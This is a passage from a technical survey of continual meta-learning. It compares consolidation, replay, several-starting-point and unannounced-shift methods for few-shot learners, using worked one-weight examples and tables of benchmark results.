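If $g_1=(1,-1)$ and $g_2=(0,2)$, then $s=0.5$ and $g=(1,0)$. The learner keeps only the part of the update that doesn't increase the penalty. In practice, Le and colleagues add a small constant to $s$ for extra protection.

MetaCL was tested with EWC and with two other ways of scoring importance. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 10 per species for training, final average accuracy was 9.8% for plain fine-tuning, 32.7% for EWC and 45.7% for EWC with MetaCL. With a fixed weight on the penalty, MetaCL still reached 44.9%, so nearly all the gain came from the new gradient. On CIFAR-100 with 20 pictures per class, MetaCL raised EWC's accuracy from 33.5% to 38.3%. The benefit shrank with more data. For one of the other importance scores, it was about five points with 20 or 50 pictures per class and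 one point with 500.

Le and colleagues also measured how well the network learned each new task, compared with a fresh network trained on that task alone. On the bird dataset, EWC's network was 17.4 points worse than the fresh one, and MetaCL reduced this gap to 8.5 points. Plain fine-tuning was 15.3 points worse, so EWC's penalty accounted for only a small part of its gap. No method they tried could learn from one or five pictures per class without overfitting. A learner with so few examples needs some kind of preparation in advance.

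### Fast and slow weights

In *Few-shot Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) meta-trained their learner with MAML on many classes before giving it a sequence of 5-way 5-shot tasks. At each stage, it had to recognise all the classes in the sequence so far.

Storing every training picture was easy, since there were only 25 per task, but a network that replayed all the old pictures while learning new ones still gradually lost its ability to learn a further task from five examples per class. Wang and colleagues also found that the Fisher information in the network's feature layers collapsed when the network moved from meta-training to a particular task, and they interpreted this as forgetting. This is doubtful evidence, because a network that has memorised 25 pictures will predict their labels with high confidence, which alone lowers the Fisher information.

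Their solution, two-step consolidation, keeps two copies of the weights. The slow weights are the starting point, and the fast weights learn the actual tasks. For each new task, the learner does the following:

1. Measure how strongly the new examples pull on each slow weight, and add this to a running total of the weight's importance.
2. Copy the slow weights into the fast weights.
3. Train the fast feature layers briefly on the new and stored pictures, with a penalty for moving important weights, and then train the output layer until it converges.
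4. Move the slow weights a small fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the fast weights.

With $\beta=0.01$, the slow weights cover at most about a tenth of the distance in ten tasks. Unlike EWC's penalty, this one uses a squashing function to keep every importance score between 0 and 1. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, EWC and similar methods put a very strong penalty on a few weights and almost none on the rest.

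The figures below are percentage accuracies at the end of the longest sequences. In the last column, the learner was meta-trained on tieredImageNet, a larger set of ImageNet photographs, and then learned bird species.

| Method | Omniglot | miniImageNet | tieredImageNet | tieredImageNet, then birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of all old pictures | 92.1 | 18.1 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Replay with EWC | 94.0 | 25.3 | 22.0 | 15.9 |
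| Joint training | 95.0 | 28.8 | 23.0 | 23.4 |
| Two-step consolidation | 96.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 |

Joint training returns to the original meta-learned weights at every stage and trains on all the pictures so far. Replay trains on the same pictures but continues from the weights learned on the last task. Since both use the same data, the gap of about 11 points between them on miniImageNet comes from replay losing the original starting point. Two-step consolidation does slightly better than joint training because it lets the starting point improve a little with each task. Even freezing the feature layers after meta-training gave 26.8% accuracy on miniImageNet, well above replay.

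EWC closed most of the gap on the two sets of ImageNet photographs but little of it on the birds, where the tasks were furthest from the meta-training data. For tasks that far away, keeping a protected copy of the starting point is safer than relying on a penalty. Unlike BOMLA, this learner stores all its old examples and retrains on them for every task, which takes a lot of compute on a long stream.

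### Consolidating a generator of weights

In *Meta-Consolidation for Continual Learning* (2020), Joseph and Balasubramanian apply consolidation to a generator of classifier weights rather than to the classifier itself. Their method, MERLIN, learns to generate the weights of a classifier for a given task, so the generator has to be protected from forgetting.

For each task, MERLIN trains ten small classifiers on random subsets of the data. It then cuts their weights into chunks of 300 numbers and trains a variational autoencoder on them, a network that compresses its input to a short code, here two numbers, and learns to rebuild the input from the code. MERLIN stores a separate distribution over codes for each task. To consolidate, it draws codes for every task so far, generates the corresponding classifier weights and retrains the autoencoder on them. This is a form of replay that uses synthetic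 weights instead of old images.

At test time, MERLIN generates 30 classifiers, fine-tunes them on a small store of old examples and takes a majority vote. On miniImageNet, divided into ten tasks, it reached 40.1% average accuracy, compared with 28.1% for EWC and 38.8% for iCaRL, a replay method. With an untrained autoencoder, it reached 16.1%, so the generated weights did contribute. The vote also contributed a lot, since a single generated classifier reached 30.1%, only slightly better than EWC and the 27.5% of plain fine-tuning. The other methods did not use an ensemble.

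MERLIN's tasks had 1,000 or 2,500 training images each, and Joseph and Balasubramanian leave few-shot learning to future work. The generator might suit few-shot learning because it could in principle produce a classifier from only a description of a new task. The experiments don't show whether it can, since they test only tasks it has already learned.

### Adapters on large pretrained models

EWC is awkward for large models because it needs an extra copy of all the weights and an importance score for each. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer parameters. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix and learns an update to it as the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = AB$. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, trained one such adapter on each task in turn, merged it into the model afterwards and used EWC to protect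 what the model had learned from earlier tasks.

Zheng and colleagues penalise changes to the product of $A$ and $B$ rather than to each separately, because separate penalties can discourage changes that have no effect on the model. For example, if $A$ and $B$ were single numbers, changing them from 2 and 3 to 3 and 2 would leave their product at 6. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, penalising the product gave 87.9% final accuracy, compared with 86.4% for separate penalties and 83.0% for no penalty.

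Their main experiments used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of labelled photographs. The table gives final accuracy and plasticity, both in per cent. Plasticity here is accuracy on each task just after learning it, relative to a model trained on that task alone.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain LoRA | Accuracy, with EWC | Accuracy, joint training | Plasticity, plain LoRA | Plasticity, with EWC |
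|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 87.9 | 92.8 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| DomainNet (six visual styles) | 69.8 | 73.5 | 76.8 | 97.9 | 93.8 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) | 64.9 | 72.9 | 81.7 | 99.6 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 40.0 | 59.9 | 65.0 | 97.6 | 92.8 |

These EWC results are much better than those of Wu and colleagues, who trained a network from scratch in one pass. I think this is because a pretrained model already has good general features, so each task needs only a small change and the curvature estimated on earlier tasks stays accurate for longer. But no experiment here varies pretraining alone.

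One setting, $\lambda=10^7$, worked on all four datasets, which makes tuning easier than it was for BOMLA. However, the best $\lambda$ depends on how the Fisher information is computed. With the exact version, estimated from 500 random examples, the best $\lambda$ was $10^5$ and accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose slightly, to 88.3%. Zheng and colleagues also tested a language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on sequences of five text-classification datasets. EWC averaged 63.1% over three task orders, about three points more than two other adapter methods. They acknowledge that the importance estimates become less accurate as sequences get longer, and suggest re-estimating them with stored examples, which would require keeping old data.

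How much the penalty reduces plasticity depends on its strength. *GAIN* (2026) trained an adapter for the language model GPT-2 Large on one text domain after another, and estimated the Fisher information from only 64 sequences per domain. In the table, negative numbers are improvements.

| $\lambda$ | Change on the new domain | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
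| 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |

The weakest penalty removed most of the forgetting while barely reducing the gain on new domains, as one would expect if the domains depend largely on different weights. Stronger penalties made the model better on old domains than before, but reduced the gain on new ones by up to two-fifths. Neither adapter study measured how well the model could learn unfamiliar classes from a few examples after a long sequence of tasks. EWC did badly on that test in the study by Inamdar and colleagues.

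## Keeping old data, or several starting points

Weight consolidation leaves the learner with a single starting point that has to serve every task distribution. A learner with enough memory can store old tasks and keep training on them, which avoids the errors of using a stored penalty in their place. It can also store several starting points and choose among them, so that none has to serve every distribution.

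### Follow the Meta-Leader

Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*, studied a learner that receives tasks one at a time, without assuming that the tasks come from a fixed source. In round $t$ the learner holds a starting point $\theta_t$, adapts it to the new task with a procedure $U_t$ (for instance one gradient step) and incurs the loss $f_t(U_t(\theta_t))$. The goal is to do nearly as well as the best single starting point anyone could have picked after seeing all the tasks. The shortfall is called regret:

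$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(U_t(\theta_t)) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(U_t(\theta))$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average gap per task shrinks towards zero.

Their algorithm, Follow the Meta-Leader, moves after each round to the starting point that would have done best on all the tasks so far:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{t} f_k(U_k(\theta))$$

Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues proved that its regret grows only as $\log T$ when adaptation is a single, sufficiently small gradient step. The proof assumes that every loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature in every direction. The loss after adaptation is then also strongly convex, with at least an eighth of the original minimum curvature, so a standard result from online learning applies. Neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, and *No-regret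 Non-convex Online Meta-Learning* (2019) aims to drop the assumption.

The one-weight model satisfies the conditions, and it shows that low regret guarantees little when the tasks change. In this model, Follow the Meta-Leader sets the starting point to the average of all the ideal weights so far. Suppose the stream has many tasks from A and then equally many from B, with one example each and $\rho=0.8$. The loss is about 0.40 during A. During B the starting point moves gradually from 0 to 2, and the loss averages 2.96. The average over the whole stream is 1.68, the same as for the best fixed starting point, 2, so the regret per task is almost zero. Yet the learner would have done better on B by ignoring its starting point and copying the one example, which gives a loss of 2.00.

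Follow the Meta-Leader can't solve for the best starting point exactly with neural networks, so it keeps the data from every task and takes MAML steps on stored tasks picked at random. One test used 56 versions of handwritten digit recognition, combining seven background colours, two sizes and four rotations, with 900 images each. The algorithm needed fewer and fewer images to reach 90% accuracy as tasks went by. It outperformed a single model trained on all the data, with or without fine-tuning on each task, and a new model trained for each task. Another test involved estimating the position and angle of objects in 90 synthetic scenes, and the algorithm learned many of these tasks from 10 images.

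These experiments measure how quickly the learner picks up new tasks. Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues say that they avoid forgetting by storing everything, and that the growing resources this requires are a concern. If one new task arrives per round and the learner makes ten updates on each stored task every round, a stream of 100 tasks takes about 50,000 updates, and a stream of 100,000 tasks takes about 50 billion. Capping the updates per round limits the compute, but each old task then gets a shrinking share of the training, and the stored data still grows.

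### A store of fixed size

The usual way to cap the store is reservoir sampling, which keeps $M$ items from a stream of unknown length:

1. Put the first $M$ items in the store.
2. When item number $t$ arrives, with $t>M$, draw a whole number $j$ at random from 1 to $t$.
3. If $j\le M$, put the new item in slot $j$ and discard the old one. Otherwise discard the new item.

Every item so far then has the same chance, $M/t$, of being in the store. The new item enters with probability $M/t$. An older item had a chance of $M/(t-1)$ of being there before, and it loses its slot with probability $1/t$, so its chance becomes

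$$\frac{M}{t-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{M}{t}$$

The method needs no task boundaries, which makes it convenient for a stream that changes without notice.

A few-shot learner that keeps old data can store whole tasks or single pictures. If labels are local to each task, a single picture labelled "class 1" is useless, so the simplest choice is to store whole tasks, support set and query set together. A 5-way 1-shot task with 15 query pictures per class takes up 80 pictures, so a store of 1,000 pictures holds only 12 such tasks. Storing pictures with their true class names uses the space better, because the learner can build many new tasks from the same pictures, but somebody has to supply those names.

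Replay also compromises between old and new tasks. In the one-weight model, training on B while replaying many tasks from A minimises the same objective as consolidation, with the weight on the replayed tasks in place of $\lambda$, so weighting A and B equally again leaves a loss of 1.68 on both distributions. In a real network, replay has the advantage of measuring the old loss at the current weights, but a small store of old tasks may represent them badly.

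### Ten datasets and 100,000 tasks

*Learning to Learn and Remember Super Long Multi-Domain Task Sequence* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a much longer stream, with 10,000 meta-training tasks from each of ten image datasets. The datasets were, in order, sketches, aircraft, birds, miniImageNet, Omniglot, plants, logos of electronics brands, CIFAR-FS, fungi and logos of household brands. The method stores tasks in a plain reservoir, and its new contribution is to use them to set a separate learning rate for every weight.

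After each update on current tasks, the learner computes the loss of the new weights on stored tasks. For weight $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient on the current tasks and $m_i$ the gradient on the stored ones. The learning rate $\lambda_i$ then changes by

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \eta\, m_i\, g_i$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the two gradients have the same sign, the update for the current tasks also helps the old ones, and the rate goes up. If the signs differ, the rate goes down. With $g_i=3$, $m_i=-2$ and $\eta=0.001$, for example, the rate falls by 0.006. The effect resembles weight consolidation, in that weights that matter for old tasks move slowly, but the learner keeps re-estimating which weights those are.

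Two further measures limit forgetting. All datasets share the lower layers, but each has its own small subnetwork on top, which the learner freezes when training on that dataset ends. The learner also freezes the shared layers partway through a dataset if further training has not improved a score for a set number of steps. This score is the sum of the fit to stored tasks, the fit to current tasks and the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

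The table shows results for prototypical networks on 5-way 5-shot tasks, using classes the model had not trained on, drawn from all ten datasets. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on a dataset between the end of training on it and the end of the stream. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) | Accuracy straight after each dataset (%) |
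|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 46.8 | 23.0 | 67.5 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 49.9 | 14.5 | 62.9 |
| Replay from a reservoir | 49.6 | 18.9 | 66.5 |
| Wang, Shen and colleagues | 55.3 | 11.2 | 65.3 |
| Joint training on all ten | 66.3 | – | – |

Plain replay recovered less than three points of the 19.5-point accuracy gap between sequential and joint training. Consolidation reached about the same accuracy as replay, but it forgot less and learned each new dataset less well. The full method lost about two points on new datasets and gained 8.5 points overall. It gained less with a simplified MAML that adapts only the output layer. Its final accuracy there was 51.6%, compared with 47.0% for replay and 68.2% for joint training.

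Because the method also uses adaptive rates, freezing and separate subnetworks, we can't tell from these totals how much the stored tasks contributed. The subnetworks mean it also partly counts as keeping several starting points. Wang, Shen and colleagues list the random choice of stored tasks as a limitation and suggest picking the most informative ones.

### An old model in place of old data

Sometimes a learner can't keep old data because of privacy or space limits, but can keep a copy of its old model. In a technique called distillation, this copy can serve as a reference while the learner trains on new data. The standard version trains the new model to match the old model's answers on old pictures. A few-shot learner in this situation doesn't have the old pictures, and it has no fixed set of answers because each task has its own classes.

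Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Meta-Learning via Indirect Discriminant Alignment*, solved this for prototypical networks by storing one average embedding, or centre, for each old class. The old and new models each embed a new picture, and the usual prototypical-network formula, with squared distances, turns these embeddings into probabilities $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ over the same few randomly chosen old centres. The training loss is the usual few-shot loss on the new data plus the KL divergence between $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$. This penalty discourages changes in how closely a new picture, say of an orange, resembles old classes such as apples.

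Suppose there are two centres, at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the old model puts a new picture at $(0.5,0)$. The squared distances are 2.25 and 0.25, which gives probabilities of 12% and 88%. If the new model moves the picture to $(0.5,3)$, both squared distances grow by 9, the probabilities stay the same and there is no penalty. If it moves the picture to $(-0.5,0)$, the probabilities swap and the penalty is about 1.5. The new model can therefore change the embedding without penalty in directions that don't help tell the old classes apart. A penalty on the squared change in the embedding would be nine times as large for the first move as for the second.

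Liu and colleagues compared this method with retraining a model from scratch on all the data at every stage, and found similar final accuracy on standard few-shot benchmarks. However, they tested a 12-layer network on variants of ImageNet, so the new photographs resembled the old ones. The penalty measures the new model only on new pictures. If a learner moves from characters to photographs, it may keep the photographs in the right place relative to the old centres while the characters drift.

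A generative model can produce its own old data instead of storing it. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small language model with 2 million weights learned to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse them, sort them and add them in modular arithmetic. It forgot the earlier tasks when trained on one after another, but forgetting disappeared when it also trained on samples it had generated itself, with a penalty for changing its old predictions on them. Forgetting also depended on the size of the model, the amount of data and the learning rates, so self-generated replay will not always be enough. The method also requires a model that can generate realistic examples, which most few-shot image classifiers can't do.

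### Heart simulators for a stream of patients

Doctors can use a simulation of a patient's heart to plan treatment, but fitting one to the patient is slow. One conventional method needs about 100 simulations of five minutes each. *CoMetaPNS* (Missel, Jiang and Wang, 2026) replaces the simulator with a neural network and uses meta-learning to personalise it. One part of the network turns one to five recordings from a patient into a short vector, the patient's embedding. The other part uses this vector to predict how electrical activity will spread from a given starting place. Adapting to a new patient takes half a second and doesn't change the network's weights. Training on one patient after another does change them, so the network can forget how to personalise itself for earlier patients.

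The main experiment used nine simulated patients, made from three heart shapes with three patterns of scar tissue each. They arrived one after another, and the learner had a store of 200 simulations, about 45% of the data. It knew when the patient changed but not whether the next one was new. To find out, it models the embeddings of stored simulations as a mixture of Gaussian clusters and does the following at each change:

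1. Compute the embeddings of the first recordings from the incoming patient and their average log-likelihood under the clusters.
2. If this is negative, treat the patient as new and train the network. If it is positive, treat the patient as known, take the identity most common in the matching cluster and adapt without training.
3. While the patient's data arrive, keep a sample of them in a temporary reservoir.
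4. At the next change, refit the clusters with one more added for the temporary sample, drop any with a weight below 0.05 and merge the sample into the main store. If the patient was new, rebalance the store so that every known patient has an equal number of entries.

Skipping training for known patients saved 37.7% of the processing time. The threshold of zero is somewhat arbitrary because the log-likelihood depends on the scale of the embeddings. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak log-density of 1.4, but one with a standard deviation of 1 peaks at −0.9, so even a perfect match to the second would look new. Training pulls the embeddings towards a standard scale, which limits the problem. The clusters also sometimes merged patients with the same heart shape and similar scars.

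Without replay, every model that Missel and colleagues tested learned the current patient about as well as with replay but got much worse on earlier ones. With replay, the continually trained network matched one trained on all nine patients together. Its predictions had a spatial correlation of 0.79 with the true activity, against 0.74 for joint training, and its overlap with the true scar region was 0.83, against 0.86. Both differences were within the spread of the results. These figures come from a simpler version that counts every change as a new patient. A version that adapted with MAML used the same replay but reached only 0.40 and 0.48 on the same two measures, so replay did not make up for a poor adaptation method.

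Another test showed why identifying patients matters. One patient appeared only at the start, and three others then took turns until the stream had changed patients 25 times. By the end, the simpler scheme held about 5 simulations from the first patient among its 200, and performance on that patient had collapsed. A reservoir would be expected to hold about 8, since the patient supplied about one twenty-sixth of the stream. The clustering scheme recognised the returning patients, kept about 50 simulations from each of the four patients and preserved performance on the first.

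Replay was less successful at preserving general ability. When Missel and colleagues applied the networks directly to recordings from an animal experiment, the continually trained network reached a correlation of 0.22 and the jointly trained one 0.45. A network pretrained jointly on the simulated patients and then fine-tuned on some of the animal recordings reached 0.56. These estimates are rough because the whole data set contained only 20 recordings, but they fit the finding of Hess and colleagues that continual training can make a network lose general features even when it does well on the tasks it has seen.

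### When replay increases forgetting

Training on some old data can make a learner forget more, even when the labels have no noise and one set of weights solves every task exactly. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* for linear regression with more weights than examples in each task. The learner trains on each task until its error is zero. Among the weights that fit the current data, gradient descent reaches those closest to where it started.

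A model with three weights can show the mechanism. Its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$, the true weights are $(0,1,-1)$, and the learner starts at $(0,0,0)$. The old task has two examples, $a=(1,0,0)$ and $b=(1,1,1)$, which both have a true output of 0, so the learner already gets them right. The new task has one example, $c=(0,1,0)$, with a true output of 1.

Without replay, the smallest change that fits $c$ sets the weights to $(0,1,0)$. The output for $a$ is still 0, but the output for $b$ is now 1, a squared error of 1. If the learner replays $b$ while learning $c$, the smallest change that fits both sets the weights to $(-\frac12,1,-\frac12)$. This corrects the output for $b$ but changes the output for $a$ to $-\frac12$, a squared error of 0.25.

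That is a good tradeoff if each example appears in one old task. But suppose there are ten old tasks, all containing $a$ and only one containing $b$. The average error per old task is 0.1 without replay and 0.25 with it. As the number of old tasks grows, the error without replay shrinks towards zero while the error with replay stays at 0.25. This is a small example of the worst-case theorem of Mahdaviyeh and colleagues. Replaying both $a$ and $b$ would give the exact solution with no forgetting.

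Their other main theorem shows that, for some pairs of tasks, even replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average, including when the number replayed is a fixed fraction of the number of weights. The tasks in the pairs they construct are close to each other. They also show that replay does no harm if there would be no forgetting without it. The same is true, on average over random true weights, if the smallest angle between the directions the two tasks leave undetermined is more than 45 degrees.

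Replaying old data can also increase forgetting in small neural networks. When a network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replaying a few old digits always reduced forgetting. When it learned 0 against 6 and then 1 against 7, replaying two old digits increased forgetting, and replay reduced it only with four or more. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues suspect that the similar shapes of 0 and 6 cause this by making the first task sensitive to the choice of examples. In an experiment with digits rotated by 45 degrees, replaying a single 4 reduced forgetting by about 3 points, while replaying a single 5 made hardly any difference.

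The harm comes from replaying too little old data, so a few-shot learner that stores a reasonable amount may never have this problem. But such learners often keep only a handful of tasks from each old distribution to represent a whole family of tasks. None of the theorems covers meta-learning, so it is still unknown how often this harms a starting point.

Two other theoretical results concern how much old data to store. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, found that even replaying all the old data can leave some forgetting if the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the signal in an earlier one. They recommend learning tasks with a strong signal first. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, derived a limit on the gap between training and test error that is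 tightest with a single stored example. This is a weak reason to store little, because a tighter limit on the gap does not imply a lower test error. The theorem also assumes that the trained weights are independent of which old examples the learner stored, which is hard to justify when the learner trains on those examples.

### Several starting points

The method of Jerfel and colleagues keeps a set of starting points, called components, and adds to it when none of them suits a new task. It does not need to know when the source of tasks changes. For each task it does the following:

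1. Adapt to the support set from every existing component, and also from a fresh one drawn from a general prior.
2. Score each result by how well it fits the support set, with a bonus for components that have already taken many tasks.
3. If the fresh component's share of the total score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, keep it. Otherwise discard it.
4. Make a MAML update to every component on the query set, weighted by its share.

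In symbols, component $\ell$ gets a share $\gamma_\ell$ of the task given by

$$\gamma_\ell \propto n_\ell\; p(S\mid\theta'_\ell), \qquad \gamma_{\text{new}} \propto \zeta\; p(S\mid\theta'_{\text{new}})$$

Here $n_\ell$ is the number of tasks already in the component, $\theta'_\ell$ are the weights after adapting from it, and $\zeta$ controls how readily new components are added. This rule is a Chinese restaurant process, named after an imagined restaurant where each new customer tends to join a crowded table but occasionally sits at an empty one. A mixture that uses this rule is called a Dirichlet process mixture.

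In the one-weight model, two starting points at 0 and 4 restore a loss of 0.40 on both A and B, provided the learner knows which one to use. If it has to infer this from the support set, and the counts are equal, the rule is to pick whichever starting point is nearer to the average of the examples. With a single example, noise makes the learner pick the wrong one 19% of the time, which gives a loss of 5.52. The average loss is then 1.35, worse than the 1.11 from a single starting point halfway between the two at the best $\rho$.

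| Distance between centres | Examples per task | Loss, two starting points, source known | Loss, two starting points, source guessed | Loss, one starting point halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Several starting points help most when the distributions are far apart, because a compromise then performs worst and the distributions are easiest to distinguish. Blending the two adapted weights according to their probabilities, instead of choosing one, would reduce 1.35 to about 1.06, only just better than the compromise.

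Images usually make the choice easier than a single number does, since a drawn character looks nothing like a photograph. But in a classification task, the score above doesn't use this difference directly, because it measures only how well the adapted weights predict the support labels. After several steps on five pictures, every component may predict those five labels almost perfectly, so the score is little help in picking the right one. Missel and colleagues compare embeddings of the recordings instead. Wang, Shen and colleagues choose among their subnetworks at test time by comparing a task's embedding with an average stored for each dataset.

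The bonus for popular components also makes the method slow to open new ones. Suppose one component at 0 has taken 100 tasks, $\zeta=1$, and the first task from B arrives with a single example at 4. Even if the fresh component fits it perfectly, its share is only about 3.5%, because the existing component fits worse by a factor of 3.6 but starts with a hundredfold advantage. Whether the method opens a new component therefore depends heavily on how low the experimenter sets $\epsilon$.

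Jerfel and colleagues first tested a fixed number of components on ordinary miniImageNet, where the source of tasks doesn't change. On 5-way 1-shot tasks, two to five components reached accuracies between 49.6% and 51.5%, against 48.7% for MAML, with margins of error of about 1.5 points or more. The gain was small and did not rise steadily with the number of components, as one would expect when the tasks are all of one kind. To create changing streams, they applied artistic filters to the images to make different kinds of task, and the method added a specialised component when the tasks changed.

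Extra starting points can take little memory. Each component in that network has 32,773 weights, which take up about as much memory as six uncompressed miniImageNet pictures of 84 × 84 pixels. For a model with a billion weights, a full copy would take several gigabytes, and stored pictures would take less. Compute also grows with the number of components, because the learner adapts to each task from every component before it can choose one. Wang, Shen and colleagues judged that the method could not scale to their stream of 100,000 tasks.

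A new component drawn from a general prior also has to learn everything from scratch. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) applies the same restaurant rule to robot control but uses a meta-trained model as the first component. The learner then adds others when the data require them.

### Components that share what they know

Jerfel and colleagues store each component as a single set of weights, without recording how certain the learner is about them. In *Variational Continual Bayesian Meta-Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2021) made each component a Gaussian distribution over starting weights and let the restaurant rule decide how many components there are. Their method combines a mixture with BOMVI's kind of consolidation. They found that it transferred better between dissimilar tasks and forgot less than earlier methods on changing streams.

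Both mixtures treat the components as alternatives, so each task belongs to one of them. In *Adaptive Compositional Continual Meta-Learning*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2023) object that this stops dissimilar tasks from sharing what they have in common. If sketches of birds and photographs of birds fall into different components, for instance, each component has to learn about birds separately. They also point out that these mixtures only grow, even when some components are redundant.

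In their method, each task uses a subset of the components. Four components can then cover up to 15 kinds of task, one for each non-empty subset, whereas a mixture that assigns each task a single component could cover only four. The method also removes components found to be superfluous. It outperformed strong earlier methods in their experiments. However, inferring a subset is harder than inferring a single component, and a learner with five pictures has little evidence to work from.

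## Streams in which the shifts are not announced

At the end of each dataset, BOMLA measures which weights matter, so it must be given the boundaries between datasets. A deployed learner doesn't have these boundaries and has to infer each shift from its own errors. It must then determine whether to change its initial weights or only the weights adapted to the current task.

### The OSAKA benchmark

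In the OSAKA benchmark of Caccia and colleagues, a learner may pre-train on one task distribution before it faces a long stream of small batches. At each step it predicts the labels of a batch, receives the correct labels and may update its weights before the next batch. The next batch comes from the same task with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise the stream switches to another task without a signal. A task therefore lasts $1/(1-\alpha)$ steps on average, which is 50 at $\alpha=0.98$ and 10 at $\alpha=0.90$, the two values tested.

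The three streams mix tasks from the pre-training distribution with unfamiliar ones:

| Stream | Pre-training | What the stream adds |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 1,000 Omniglot characters | The other characters, handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) |
| Synbols | Characters from known alphabets, on varied backgrounds | A new alphabet, and telling fonts apart |
| Tiered-ImageNet | Photographs from one set of ImageNet categories | Two further sets of categories, one of them less similar |

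In the first two streams, half the tasks come from the pre-training distribution and a quarter from each of the two new ones, so old kinds of task keep returning. The font task uses characters from the pre-training alphabet, but the learner must answer a different question about them, so the right answer depends on both the picture and the current task.

Most tests of continual learning score the final model on every old task. OSAKA uses cumulative accuracy instead, the average over all the predictions made during the stream:

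$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a(\theta_{t-1};\, x_t, y_t)$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy on batch $t$ of the weights $\theta_{t-1}$, which the learner had before it received that batch's labels. Accuracy is nearly always low on the first batch after a switch, because the weights still fit the previous task. At $\alpha=0.90$, a switch happens on one step in ten. On a 4-way task, a learner that guessed on the first batch after each switch and was otherwise perfect would score 92.5%. At $\alpha=0.98$ it would score 98.5%, so part of the difference between scores at the two settings comes from the switch rate rather than the learner.

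### Whether to retain or adapt

Cumulative accuracy weights each kind of task by its share of the stream. Suppose that 90% of tasks in the one-weight model come from A and 10% from B, with one example per task and $\rho=0.8$. The best single starting point is then 0.4, close to A's centre at 0 and far from B's at 4. The loss is 0.45 on A and 4.55 on B, which averages 0.86 over the stream. A starting point halfway between the centres would give a loss of 1.68 on both A and B, so its average loss over the stream would be almost twice as high. A learner tuned for cumulative accuracy will therefore lose most of its ability on B.

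Caccia and colleagues intended the score to allow this. They argue that partly forgetting a rare task frees capacity for common ones, and that demanding full retention from a learner with limited compute is unrealistic. They also acknowledge that a diagnostic system trained on one group of patients after another could become worse at diagnosing the earlier groups.

Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, defend adaptation more generally. Most methods against forgetting try to match a learner that trains jointly on all the data so far. They argue that this is the right target only if future tasks will resemble past ones, because after a permanent change, old data bias the learner towards conditions that will not return. Their argument builds on a 2025 proof by Kumar and colleagues that a learner with limited compute should keep only information that helps to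 predict the future. The argument also fits Javed and Sutton's "Big World Hypothesis", that the world is too large for any bounded learner to model completely.

To find out when old data help, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues compare two learners that make the same number of updates with the same batch size. The joint learner trains on a mixture of all the tasks so far. The independent learner starts again from random weights at each task. The advantage of joint training on a task, in average error, is

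$$-I + (\delta_{\text{independent}} - \delta_{\text{joint}})$$

$I$ is how much higher the joint learner's error on the current task is once both learners have stopped improving. Each $\delta$ is a learner's average extra error while it is still improving. Longer tasks shrink both values of $\delta$ but leave $I$ alone. If $I$ is positive, joint training therefore stops paying off when tasks last longer than

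$$N_{\max} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{independent}} - \Delta_{\text{joint}}}{I}$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra error summed over all the steps of a task. For example, if starting afresh adds 100 units of error in total and joint training ends up with an error 0.05 higher, the break-even point is 2,000 steps.

Their experiments show that either learner can win:

| Stream | Independent (%) | Joint (%) |
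|---|---|---|
| CLEAR: photographs of ten classes, changing gradually from 2004 to 2014 | 46.5 | 68.1 |
| MD5: five unrelated image datasets | 47.0 | 43.0 |
| MT10: ten simulated robot tasks (success rate) | 51.4 | 27.4 |

On CLEAR, the advantage of joint training fell from 21.6 points to about 10 when each task grew from 3,000 to 12,000 steps.

For few-shot learners, this analysis mostly favours retention. With five examples per task, a learner that starts from random weights never catches up, and Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues agree that joint training is most valuable when tasks are short. But the value of keeping a starting point depends on how long the stream stays with one task distribution, rather than on the length of each task. If a learner moves to photographs and sees thousands of photograph tasks, it has time to build a new starting point, and a starting point that must also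 suit drawn characters may hold it back.

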